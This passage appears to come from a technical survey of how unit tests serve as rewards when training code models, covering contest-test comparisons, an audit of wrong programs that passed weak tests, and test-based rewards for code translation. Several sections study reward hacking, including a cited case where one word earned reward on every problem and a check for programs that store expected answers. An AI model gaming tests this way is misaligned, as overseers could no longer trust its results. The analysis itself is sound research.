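A model's mistakes change during training, and no fixed collection of programs can reproduce that change. A test set that rejects 90% of a model's wrong programs at the start of training may reject far fewer later, once the model has learned from the wrong programs that passed.

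## Training runs that change only the tests

Precision and recall measure how well a set of tests judges programs, but not how much a model gains from training on more accurate verdicts. To measure that gain directly, researchers can train the same model twice, on the same tasks with the same settings, and change only the tests that decide the reward. In such comparisons, more accurate tests seem to produce a better model on contest problems, but replacing three tests per task with about a hundred made almost no difference on short Python exercises.

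### Contest problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO. One run used the HardTests tests and the other used TACO's. Both runs used GRPO and gave a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. From the first 100 steps of each run, they took the checkpoint with the best validation reward and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten is.

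| | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests' tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

With 105 problems, each one is worth 0.95 points. The HardTests model's pass@1 lead over the TACO model is therefore less than three problems, and its gain over the untrained model is one. Its pass@10 lead is eight problems, which is harder to dismiss as chance. If it solved eight problems that the TACO model missed and missed none that the TACO model solved, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If those counts were twelve and four, the figure would be about 8%. Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs, and the results include only one figure per test set, with no error bars.

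Another experiment by He and colleagues gives some idea of the noise in these scores. They had Qwen3-4B write five answers to each of 4,989 problems, then fine-tuned copies of the model on one answer per problem. Pass@1 was 36.00% for the copy trained on answers that passed HardTests' tests, 34.00% for the one trained on failed answers, and 32.75% for the one trained on randomly chosen answers. All three did worse than the original model. Random answers include some correct ones, so training on them should work no worse than training on wrong answers, yet the score was 1.25 points lower. Differences of about a point on these 105 problems probably mean very little. The pass@10 scores were in the expected order, with 60.00% for passed answers, 57.14% for random ones, and 54.92% for failed ones.

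It is also unclear which fault in TACO's tests held the model back. They accept more wrong programs than HardTests' tests do, but they also reject about a fifth of correct ones. For example, one problem asks for $T/X$ to within 0.001. A correct program printed the answer to ten decimal places, and TACO rejected it because the text didn't match. A model trained on these tests gets no reward for some correct programs, and making the tests catch more wrong programs would not fix that.

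Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, after fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out groups in which every answer gets the same reward. A program earned +1 for passing all the tests and −1 otherwise. The researchers averaged the results of 15 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem from August 2024 to February 2025.

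| Difficulty | CodeContests tests | CodeContests+ tests | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |

Training with the new tests gave better results at every difficulty level, which is mildly reassuring, though again there are no repeated runs. The new tests removed only about one failure in sixty on hard problems, compared with one in eight on medium problems. The small gain on hard problems is surprising because false positives should do the most harm there.

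Two features of this comparison make its result hard to interpret. First, Wang and colleagues trained only on problems where the new tests had accepted at least 90% of correct human submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. They say both runs used the same problems, so the selection ensured that the new tests were accurate on them, but not that the old tests were. Second, the old tests rejected nearly every submission on a large share of CodeContests problems. If many of those problems remained after the selection, the model trained on the old tests had fewer problems to learn from, and its disadvantage might have little to do with rewarding wrong programs.

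Cai and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-7B with their CodeContests-O tests as the reward improved its LiveCodeBench pass@1 by 9.52%. They describe this as the gain from training on the dataset. Training with the older tests would presumably also help, so the figure isn't comparable to the differences above.

### Three hand-written tests against a hundred generated ones

Zhang made a much more careful comparison, on much easier tasks. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three hand-written tests each. The EvalPlus project extended it with MBPP+, which has about 105 generated tests per exercise, with expected outputs taken from a reference program. Zhang rewarded programs for passing the hand-written tests in one set of runs and only the generated tests in the other. The hand-written and generated tests have no tests in common on 313 of the 378 exercises.

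Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps of GRPO, with eight programs per group. He repeated both kinds of run with five random seeds. He evaluated the models on 128 other MBPP exercises and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection, drawing eight programs per exercise. He scored every one of these programs with the generated tests, whichever tests had supplied the reward.

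The study was *preregistered*, meaning Zhang fixed the main design and the rule for interpreting the result before collecting the data. Under that rule, the hand-written tests would count as no worse if the upper limit of the estimated loss was below 1.5 percentage points.

The models trained on generated tests finished 0.20 points ahead of those trained on hand-written tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.75. Five other ways of calculating the interval gave upper limits between 0.70 and 1.07. During training, the hand-written tests rewarded about 59% of programs, while the generated tests rewarded about 50% (a gap of 8.37 points). Almost none of this difference showed up on new exercises.

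However, training didn't improve either set of models much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points overall. The rule would only just have excluded a loss of 1.5 points, which is nearly three-quarters of that gain. Even with the measured limit of 0.75 points, the hand-written tests could have reduced the benefit of training by over a third.

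The two-point gain may also have had little to do with which programs earned rewards. Zhang cites *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark. A third set of runs with random rewards would have shown whether the gain depended on the tests at all.

### What the disputed programs were

During training, 2,821 programs earned a reward by passing the hand-written tests but failed the generated tests. These *disputed* programs made up 8.8% of all the programs the model wrote and about 15% of those that earned a reward. Some of them may be correct, because the generated tests can be wrong too.

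Zhang needed several attempts to work out which programs were really wrong. He first planned to check a sample by hand, but 8 of the 24 verdicts depended on the quality of the tests. In a second sample, evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. He then audited all 2,821 programs under written rules for each task, and approved each rule himself. As he found more faults in the generated tests, the share of programs confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. The uncertainty range for that final share is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many disputed programs come from the same few tasks.

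The audit put the remainder down to several causes:

- **Wrong expected outputs.** One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference program overwrites its running maximum instead of keeping the larger value, so it returns 0 for "Aaa" when the answer is 1. On this exercise, 48 of the 102 generated tests demand a wrong answer.
- **Illegal inputs.** An exercise on sums of squares requires a whole number, but three of its generated tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0. Correct programs crash on them. Zhang blamed the tests for all 97 disputed programs here.
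- **Conventions the task never states.** An exercise says to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference also checks that the remaining letters are lowercase, so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 tests. In another exercise, the reference settles whether an empty expression counts as balanced, which the task leaves open. That one test was the only failure for 60 of 81 disputed programs.
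- **Time limits.** On one exercise, nearly all of the 78 disputed programs gave correct outputs but were too slow for the large generated inputs. A contest would rightly reject them, but whether a short exercise should is debatable.

These faults are concentrated in a few exercises. If each exercise counts equally, however many disputed programs it produced, the average share of those programs confirmed as wrong is 81%. The generated tests were therefore mostly right on a typical exercise with disputed programs, while a few faulty sets of tests repeatedly rejected correct programs.

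About 7% of the programs rewarded by the hand-written tests were confirmed as wrong, a fairly low error rate. The generated tests had their own errors, which also affected the final scores because generated tests were used to score the held-out exercises. The generated tests weren't stricter in every respect, since 1.25% of the programs they rewarded across the study's three models failed the hand-written tests.

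### Why the wrong programs did not spread

If training had taught the model to exploit weak tests, disputed programs should have become more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, an increase that chance could easily explain.

The reward could reinforce disputed programs, which the generated tests would have rejected. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was disputed, so all the positive advantage went to them. When a disputed and an undisputed program in the same group both passed, they received identical advantages, so GRPO did not favor either.

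Zhang argues that training merely kept selecting mistakes the model was already making. To test this, he sampled new programs from the study's three untrained models on 11 exercises where disputed programs kept appearing. On nine of the 11 (seven or ten with other ways of averaging), the characteristic output was at least as common among disputed programs before training as after it. He found no sign of deliberate cheating, such as programs that store the expected answers, and the disputed programs looked like honest attempts that contained mistakes.

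A developer can find the weak tests before training begins. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model, kept those that passed the hand-written tests and calculated the share that failed the generated tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of disputed programs during training. On the 77 exercises it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of all disputed rewards.

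Sixteen programs are too few to find every disputed case. The programs written during training revealed disputed cases in 74 exercises that had shown none before, though these added little to the total. A developer could presumably repeat the check during training, using programs the model has already written.

#### Other models and longer runs

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and registered that plan before collecting their data.

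| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed programs | 2,821 | 2,151 | 2,176 |
| Share confirmed as wrong | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Correlation with the check before training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of disputed programs on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |

The overall result held for all three models, with the upper limit of the loss below 1.5 points for each. The evidence from Llama is weaker. On the MBPP exercises alone, its interval extended above 1.5 points. Its disputed programs also received the least thorough audit, so its higher share of wrong programs may not be a real difference.

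Results differed between models on where the hand-written tests might have done harm. On 47 held-out exercises with weak hand-written tests, Qwen scored 1.60 points higher after training on the generated tests than after training on the hand-written ones, with almost no difference on the rest. Five exercises supplied 60% of that effect, and Zhang made the comparison after seeing the data, so it is only weak evidence that the average may have hidden some harm. DeepSeek showed a difference of 1.39 points in the opposite direction. Llama's difference was in the same direction as Qwen's but was too uncertain to resolve the question.

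Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each kind of reward. The proportion of groups in which only disputed programs earned a reward didn't grow. For DeepSeek this is fairly good evidence against a rise, because the experiment could reliably have detected one of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the experiment would have missed a total rise of about four points 63% of the time.

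Even 800 steps may be a short test of repeated exposure. The 2,821 disputed Qwen programs were 8.82% of the total, which implies about 32,000 programs over five runs, or 16 per step. With two groups of eight per step, each of the 250 exercises came up only about three times in 400 steps, too few for a wrong program that always passes to earn many rewards. If the 800-step runs used the same batch size, each exercise came up about six times.

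### Random errors and repeated ones

*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which Zhang describes, randomly flipped test verdicts from pass to fail and from fail to pass, with new flips each time training went through the data. Flipping up to 15% of verdicts did little damage.

The arithmetic suggests why. With 15% of verdicts flipped, correct programs earn an average reward of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.15. The difference is *Youden's index*:

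$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} = 0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70.$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study that Zhang also discusses, predicts that wrong answers disappear when $J$ is above zero and become dominant when it is below zero.

Even mediocre tests look safe by their average $J$, but $J$ can be much lower on individual tasks. The average rates that Cai and colleagues measured on human submissions give a $J$ of about 0.67 for the original CodeContests tests and 0.80 for CodeContests-O. If the tests for one task accept every correct program and also every wrong program the model tends to write, $J$ is close to zero on that task, and training doesn't push the model toward either kind of program. That fits the flat share of disputed programs in Zhang's Qwen runs.

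More training on the exercise about runs of capital letters should make the model worse at it, because the generated tests reject a correct program and accept one that copies the reference's bug. Adding a hundred tests with outputs from the same reference would not help.

Repeated errors can still ruin training, as they did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with the word "python", where a single habit could earn the model rewards on every problem. With Zhang's weak tests, the model would have to find a separate flaw for each task, and it saw each task only about three times. For example, a program that mishandles an exercise about brackets earns nothing on one about prime numbers. This is probably why the repeated errors in his study did so little harm, though neither study tested that explanation directly.

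Some coding mistakes do earn rewards across many tasks. If a dataset's inputs are always small, the model can earn rewards throughout by writing simple, slow programs. If the tests never include an empty list, the model can stop checking for one without losing reward. These mistakes seem closer to the "python" case.

### Why the results differ

| | He and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang |
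|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 billion | 32 billion | 1 to 1.5 billion |
| Training tasks | About 5,000 contest problems | Contest problems | 250 short exercises |
| Weaker tests | Inputs written by a language model | Mutated inputs | Three written by hand |
| Results reported | One per test set | One per test set | Five seeds per test set, three models |
| Lead with the stronger tests | 2.5 points in pass@1, 7.6 in pass@10 | 0.7 to 2.6 points | 0.2 points (Qwen) |

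The simplest explanation is that the weaker tests in the contest studies were much worse than those in Zhang's experiment. Most of the programs that passed TACO's tests on the hardest problems were wrong, at least when a small model wrote them. Better tests had much less to correct in Zhang's experiment, because about 85% of rewarded programs would still have passed the generated tests even if every disputed program had been wrong.

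Difficulty contributes to this, because when a model rarely succeeds, a smaller share of the programs that pass the same tests are correct. Zhang's models passed the generated tests on roughly a third to a half of their training exercises, so many of the rewarded programs were correct.

Among the weaker tests, Zhang's hand-written ones were mainly too lenient, while those from TACO and CodeContests also rejected many correct programs. Correct programs are scarce on hard problems, so refusing to reward them may well hurt training more than rewarding a few wrong ones. If so, the contest results reflect illegal inputs and missing checkers more than undetected bugs.

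The length of training can't easily explain the difference. He and colleagues used batches of 32 and chose the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps. By step 100 the model had seen at most 3,200 problems, counting repeats, from a set of about 5,000, so it saw most of them once or not at all. Any harm from TACO's tests must have come from habits that carried over between problems, because the model had little chance to repeat a mistake on the same one.

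Luck could account for part of the contest results. The spread of Zhang's five Qwen pairs on 292 exercises suggests that the gap between a single pair of runs has a standard deviation of about 0.84 points. The comparison by He and colleagues used one pair on 105 problems, where the noise is probably larger. The models and tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the 2.5-point lead in pass@1 less impressive. Wang and colleagues' gains of 0.7 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones are also well within the range that a different seed might produce.

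Model size is the hardest factor to judge, because no study varied it while keeping everything else the same. Stronger models don't necessarily write a smaller share of disputed programs. When Zhang had two much larger models write MBPP programs, 15.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs that passed the hand-written tests failed the generated ones, as did 13.6% of MiMo-v2.5-Pro's, compared with 15.3% for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had disputed programs on 65 exercises, and on 47 of them every program that passed the hand-written tests was disputed. When a strong model fails this consistently on a simple exercise, the cause may be a faulty test or an ambiguous instruction.

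A developer also can't assume that a strong model will spot the errors by reading the code. Given one wrong and one correct program by the small models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the correct one higher about 90% of the time. Given one disputed and one undisputed program of its own, it rated the undisputed one higher 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two sets of programs differ, so the drop doesn't show that the model is biased towards its own work. If many of its disputed programs were actually correct, the lower figure may partly reflect faults in the tests.

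A cleaner experiment would start with one good set of contest tests and delete some of them at random. This could only make the set more lenient, since removing a test never causes a correct program to fail. He and colleagues have already measured how much this changes the verdicts. Deleting 60% of HardTests' tests lowered precision by 5.94 points on 500 AtCoder problems, while deleting 60% of the official tests lowered it by only 0.63. Training on the full and reduced sets, with several seeds each, would show how much a six-point loss of precision affects the trained model, without illegal inputs or missing checkers confounding the result.

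## Translation systems that use the source program as the reference

A developer who wants a C program rewritten in Rust can run the C program to see what the new one should do, so nobody has to write expected answers or find an accepted solution. The model can also read the C code. If that code sorts people by age and keeps those of equal age in their original order, the model can copy this behavior. Rejecting a translation that orders them differently is therefore fairer than it would be if the task were described only in words.

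Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation*, define a correct translation $y$ of a source program $x$ by

$$y(t) = x(t) \text{ for every } t \in \mathcal{D}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the set of valid inputs. A contest problem states its limits, but a function copied from someone's project usually doesn't, so the tester has to guess what belongs in $\mathcal{D}(x)$. For example, a C function may take an array and its length, and nothing in the function's declaration says that the two must match. If a test supplies five numbers and a length of ten, the C program reads past the end of the array. That is undefined behaviour, and the output is useless as a reference.

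### From filtering translations to rewarding them

TransCoder, released in 2020, learned to translate between programming languages using separate collections of code in each language. It used *back-translation*, in which the model translates, for example, a Python function into Java and then trains to recover the original Python from that Java. This method needs no matching pairs of programs, but if the Java is wrong, the model trains on a pair that doesn't match.

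*Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) introduced TransCoder-ST, which filters out bad translations by running them on unit tests. It first generates tests for many Java functions with EvoSuite, which evolves tests with a genetic algorithm. The tests consist of simple inputs and assertions about the results, so short scripts can rewrite them in Python and C++. Keeping only the translations that passed gave a dataset of 135,000 parallel functions in the three languages.

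A filter of this kind discards failed translations, whereas reinforcement learning also trains the model to avoid them. Masud and colleagues describe how CoTran, a 2023 system, used reinforcement learning with rewards based on compiler feedback and equivalence tests. They recommend using the results of running the code as the main reward for translation wherever possible.

### Getting the same values into two languages

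Two programs in different languages can't simply exchange a list or a table in memory, so Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEPIVOT*, used JSON, a text format for numbers, strings, lists and named fields. They took Python programs from a public collection and made each one read its input and print its output as JSON. A language model wrote the inputs, with instructions to include edge cases. The researchers ran every program twice and dropped it if the outputs differed. Pairing the remaining programs with nine target languages, from C++ to Haskell, gave about a million translation tasks.

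JSON hides some differences that don't matter, such as whether a Python value is a list or a tuple. But it also adds work that has little to do with translation. C++ has no JSON parser in its standard library, so a C++ program must use another library or parse the text itself. A program that parses the JSON incorrectly fails the tests even if it translates the original logic correctly.

Ke and colleagues' system, QiMeng-MuPa, translates between C and CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's GPUs. Many of its C functions return nothing and instead change an array that the caller passes in, so a wrapper prints the array after the call. For a CUDA function that runs on the GPU, a language model writes a second wrapper that reserves GPU memory, copies the data across and starts the function. A bug in this second wrapper can make a correct translation fail.

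*Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system called TRAVEL. For each C function, a language model writes five inputs, and the system runs the original function on them and stores the outputs. Five is very few, since a translation that disagrees with the source on one input in five would still match on all five 33% of the time if the inputs were random draws. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which five generated tests ran 87.2% of the lines in the code, but line coverage can hide bugs here, as it can in VeriContest.

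Test inputs can also be recorded from runs of the source program. Syzygy, a C-to-Rust translation system described in Jain (2026), *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, runs the whole C program, records what happens inside it, and turns the recording into tests for each function. These inputs are realistic because the program actually passes them to the function, but they miss any case that the recorded runs don't reach. Syzygy uses the tests to guide the translation step by step, not to train the model.

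### Paying for a partly correct translation

Suppose a Python function takes a day of the week, numbered 0 to 6, and a number of days to move forward or back:

`def weekday(day, shift): return (day + shift) % 7`

In Python, the remainder after dividing by 7 is always between 0 and 6. In Java, it takes the sign of the number being divided, so `-1 % 7` is −1. Candidate A is a Java program that keeps the expression unchanged, and candidate B omits the remainder operation and returns `day + shift`.

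| Input | Python source | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6, 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 12 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| 2, −3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

A matches the source program on four of the five inputs and B on two. An all-or-nothing reward gives both 0, while a reward equal to the share of matches gives A 0.8 and B 0.4. Without the last input, A would have received a reward of 1 under either scheme.

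Li and colleagues pay even more for partial success. If $x$ is the share of tests passed, their reward is

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1 - \lambda^{-x}}{1 - \lambda^{-1}}, \qquad \lambda > 1,$$

plus a small separate term for answering in the right format. The curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and rises fastest at the beginning. Their reasoning is that a program passing no test lacks the main logic, while a program passing some tests has most of it and needs only a few corner cases fixed. This is a rough guide at best. B passes two tests without the one operation that matters, and a nearly perfect translation with a missing semicolon passes none.

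The effect on training depends on the other programs in the group. Take a GRPO group with one correct translation, three like A and four like B, and set $\lambda$ to 10 for illustration:

| Payment | Reward: correct / A / B | Advantage: correct / A / B |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2.65 / −0.38 / −0.38 |
| Share of matches | 1 / 0.80 / 0.40 | 1.61 / 0.75 / −0.96 |
| CodePivot's curve | 1 / 0.94 / 0.67 | 1.33 / 0.88 / −0.99 |

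An all-or-nothing reward discourages A's mistake, while the other two rewards reinforce it. When the reward is the share of matches, the three programs like A have a combined advantage of 2.25, compared with 1.61 for the correct program. But in a group with no correct program, only partial credit would move the model from B towards A.

Li and colleagues compared these schemes, along with a fourth in which the reward for partial success is smaller than the share of matches. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 2,000 translations per target language, written by Claude Sonnet 4 and checked by running them. Then they trained a separate copy of the fine-tuned model with each reward on 800 further tasks per language. The test set had 900 programs, 100 for each language.

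| Training | All nine languages | Haskell only |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.96% | 23.33% |
| Plus all-or-nothing reward | 60.56% | 28.00% |
| Plus reduced partial credit | 60.89% | 28.00% |
| Plus share of tests passed | 61.26% | 27.33% |
| Plus CodePivot's curve | 64.67% | 35.33% |

Every reward helped, and results for the first three differed by only about six programs out of 900. The model trained with CodePivot's curve solved about 31 more programs than the one rewarded for the share of tests passed. Li and colleagues attribute the curve's large gain on Haskell to weak models benefiting most from credit for partly correct programs. That explanation doesn't fit the rest of the Haskell column very well, because ordinary partial credit did no better there than no partial credit. Each reward was tested in only one training run, so some of the curve's lead may be luck.

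TRAVEL's test reward has its own way of favouring the first match:

$$r_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program doesn't compile or matches on no input,} \\ \text{share of matches} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With five inputs, the first match raises the reward by 1.2, from −1 to 0.2, and each later match adds 0.2. A program that compiles but gets every output wrong receives −1, the same as one that fails to compile.

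This makes up half of TRAVEL's reward, and the other half is a learned score for the written reasoning that precedes the translation. To get training data for the score, a search tries many sequences of reasoning steps, runs each finished translation on the five inputs, and values a sequence by how often it leads to a full match. A model then learns to predict these values. The reasoning score can outweigh the test results. A translation that matches on all five inputs but gets 0.1 for its reasoning receives 0.55, while one that matches on three and gets 0.8 receives 0.70.

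The learned score and the test reward were about equally useful for TRAVEL's version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With fine-tuning alone, the model translated 68.35% of 515 C programs correctly. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 70.10% with only the learned score, 70.29% with only the test reward, and 71.07% with both. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the learned score alone lowered the result from 57.86% with fine-tuning to 55.92%, while the test reward alone raised it slightly, to 58.06%.

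*EffiReasonTrans*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind CodeContests+), combines the share of tests passed with a reward for short answers. The length reward is highest when the answer is as long as a stored reference answer, and falls as the answer gets longer. A shorter answer gets no length reward, which is odd for a reward meant to encourage brevity. A translation that passes no tests can still earn the length reward if it is the right length.

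### A translator and a tester that train each other

QiMeng-MuPa has no numerical reward. It starts with two copies of the same language model, a Translator and a Tester, and repeats these steps:

1. The Translator translates a C or CUDA function into the other language.
2. The Tester writes inputs for the original function.
3. The system runs both versions on those inputs and keeps the example only if every output matches.
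4. Both models train on the examples that survive. The Translator learns to turn the translation back into the original, and the Tester learns to write the same inputs when shown the translation.

When the Translator trains on the reverse direction, it always learns to produce code a person wrote, with its own code serving only as the input. This training also helps the Tester with CUDA, for which training data is scarce, because tests written for a C function can be reused with its CUDA translation.

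When outputs differ, the system can't determine which model made the mistake. The translation may be wrong, or the test may have supplied an illegal input, such as an array shorter than its stated length. Ke and colleagues discard the example either way. They take a match as evidence that the tests are valid and the translation is correct, but an incorrect translation can also match if the inputs are too weak to expose its errors.

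The filter gives the Tester no incentive to improve on this. If the Tester writes an input that exposes a wrong translation, the system discards both the input and the translation, so the Tester never learns from them and easy inputs survive more often. Ma and colleagues instead rewarded their search model for making two programs disagree. Ke and colleagues measure the Tester by the share of its tests that are valid, which is little indication of how many bugs the tests catch.

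The number of surviving examples grew from 3,218 in the first round to 10,563 in the fourth. This growth could come from better translations or easier tests, so the count alone is weak evidence that the translations improved. The researchers also scored the Translator on 233 pairs of functions with tests written by GPT-4, which had no part in the training loop. The share of C-to-CUDA translations that were correct on the first attempt rose from 56.24% to 85.15% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 56.12% to 85.56% for Llama3-8B.

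Running the code was important to this result. When the researchers kept every translation, or every one that compiled, the model did better at first because it had more data. After two rounds its accuracy levelled off and then began to fall, while the model trained on translations whose outputs matched kept improving. Keeping the Tester fixed while the Translator trained lowered the Translator's score by 5.72 percentage points.

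GPT-4's tests ran 99% of the lines in the C functions. Ke and colleagues point out that these functions mostly loop over matrices and have few branches, so almost any input runs nearly all the code. The high coverage is therefore weaker evidence of thorough testing than it seems, because the result still depends heavily on the numbers and sizes in the test.

### Functions that already exist in a repository

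The same idea works for rewriting an existing function in the same language. Jain's R2E turns functions from GitHub projects into such tasks. The model receives the surrounding code and a written description of the function, then writes a new version, which the system compares with the original.

Real functions often need files, settings or objects that exist only inside the project. R2E therefore uses GPT-4-Turbo to write an *equivalence harness*, a test program that prepares whatever the function needs, runs both versions and compares the results. In one task, the function comes from TorchSig, a signal-processing toolkit, and lists the recordings in a folder. The harness creates a temporary directory, fills it with small files and calls the old and new functions on it. It then compares the number of entries and each recording's size and position in bytes.

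To check a harness, R2E runs the original function against itself. A failure means the setup is broken, a package is missing or the function gives different results each time. When GPT-4-Turbo saw only the function, 41.4% of its harnesses worked for functions that used code from their own file, and 32.1% for functions that also needed other files. Showing it the code each function depends on raised these figures to 50.0% and 46.3%.

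A harness can pass this check and still be too lenient. One that runs both functions without comparing their results would always pass, and would score very well on *branch coverage*, the share of the branches at the code's decision points that the tests take. R2E's working harnesses averaged over 92% branch coverage with every prompt Jain tried. The TorchSig harness would accept a new version with errors in any field other than size and position.

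Jain used R2E to build a benchmark of 246 tasks from 137 repositories, with an average of 11.5 tests per task, and to give models feedback for repairing their code. Jain didn't use the test harnesses as a training reward, though they could serve as one. The model sees a description instead of the original code, so such a reward would again face the problem of choices the task leaves open. R2E rewrites the descriptions to make them more precise.

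### When the source program has a bug

None of these systems has a separate rule for bugs in the source. Li and colleagues call a translation valid if it passes exactly the tests that the source program passes. Read literally, this requires a translation to fail every test the source fails, although it could give a different wrong answer. In their benchmark the source passes every test, so a translation is valid if it matches the source's outputs on those tests.

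Whether a translator should copy a bug depends on what the translation is for. Suppose a date function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, as Microsoft Excel does deliberately for compatibility with the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. If a company is moving a working system to a new language, other programs and years of saved data may depend on the wrong dates, and a translation that corrects them without warning could cause more trouble than the bug did. Li and colleagues give the example of old COBOL programs that many financial systems still rely on, where an unannounced change in a total would be unwelcome.

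If the aim is a better program, the translation should not reproduce the source program's bugs. People translate C into Rust largely to get rid of memory errors, so they want the new program to behave differently whenever the old one would read past the end of an array. A reward that compares outputs penalises any difference that a test reaches, whether it is a mistake or an improvement.

Often no test will show whether a translation copied a bug in the source program or fixed it. Suppose a source function treats every fourth year as a leap year. It is right for 2000 but wrong for 1800, 1900 and 2100, which amounts to three wrong years in every 400. Five random test years include a year the function gets wrong only about 4% of the time, so a translation that copies the bug and one that fixes it nearly always earn the same reward. A developer who wants the bug either kept or fixed has to test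 those years deliberately.

It is probably safest to translate the program and fix its bugs in separate steps. The model first translates the program with its bugs intact, and the developer compares the translation with the source. Known bugs are then corrected individually, each with a test whose expected output comes from the specification. Separating the steps also makes it much easier to find which one introduced an error. Memory errors are the exception, because undefined behaviour leaves no output to preserve.

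### Scores on the system's own kind of test

CodePivot's benchmark programs are different from its training programs, but their tests come from the same process. The scores suggest that the model learned something about those tests as well as about translation. Before any training, it translated 3.56% of the programs correctly. Fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's translations raised its score on C++ to 56.67%, although Claude scored 20.33%. A model trained only on another model's correct translations may well outscore it, but this gap is wide enough to suggest that the model also learned something simpler, such as how to read and print JSON in the format the tests require. Some of the later gain from reinforcement learning could have the same cause.

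Luo and colleagues also use generated tests for both training and evaluation, and acknowledge that these may miss corner cases. They tried TRAVEL on 100 functions from Huawei and 107 from the Linux kernel too, but had no tests for these functions. They could report only how many translations compiled and how many used Rust's "unsafe" features, which switch off some of its protections. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 54% of the Huawei translations and 38% of the Linux ones compiled. The original functions can serve as a reference only if somebody builds an environment to run them in.

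These systems mainly improve small models. On the 515 C programs, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.31% without TRAVEL's training, 25 percentage points higher than TRAVEL's best result. How much the same reward would improve a model that strong is still an open question.

EffiReasonTrans has a more independent evaluation. Its training data covers only 180 functions, each in Python, Java and C++, with at least ten tests that came with the dataset. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 3,000 worked translations of these functions. Wang and colleagues evaluated a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a different dataset with its own unit tests, after removing overlap between the two datasets. Both use problems from the website GeeksforGeeks, so the programs are still similar in kind.

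| Translation | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 56.68% | 50.86% | 71.34% | 72.20% |
| C++ to Python | 54.31% | 49.14% | 63.15% | 64.22% |
| C++ to Java | 38.17% | 39.42% | 45.44% | 47.30% |
| Python to Java | 33.20% | 35.89% | 42.74% | 45.85% |
| Java to C++ | 41.97% | 41.97% | 44.97% | 50.54% |
| Python to C++ | 26.55% | 25.48% | 29.55% | 39.61% |

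After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning improved all six translation directions, by 0.9 to 10.1 points. Without fine-tuning, it helped little and made both translations into Python worse. The reward also included answer length, so these results don't isolate the effect of the tests.

Wang and colleagues' separate unit tests and GPT-4's tests for QiMeng-MuPa are the best evidence that the gains extend beyond the training inputs, but both are short, fixed lists. None of the papers on the four systems reports running accepted translations against the source on thousands of new inputs, or proving any of them equivalent. Syzygy comes closest, but only for one program, a compression library of about 3,000 lines called Zopfli. Jain compared Syzygy's Rust translation with the original on a million inputs.

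Such a check would take little computing time for the others. CodePivot's best model successfully translated about 580 of its 900 benchmark programs. Running each of those and its source on 1,000 new inputs would take about 1.2 million runs. At a tenth of a second each, that is roughly 32 hours of processor time, or about an hour on the 32-core server that Li and colleagues used. Somebody would first have to write programs that generate inputs, to replace the individually written ones.

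## Circuits and GPU kernels trained against a running reference

Most of the systems described so far store the reference's outputs before training begins. Developers of models that write circuits or GPU kernels more often run both the candidate and the reference each time they compute a reward. Random inputs are easy to produce in both fields, because a circuit takes bits and most GPU kernels take arrays of numbers.

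### Simulating two circuits at once

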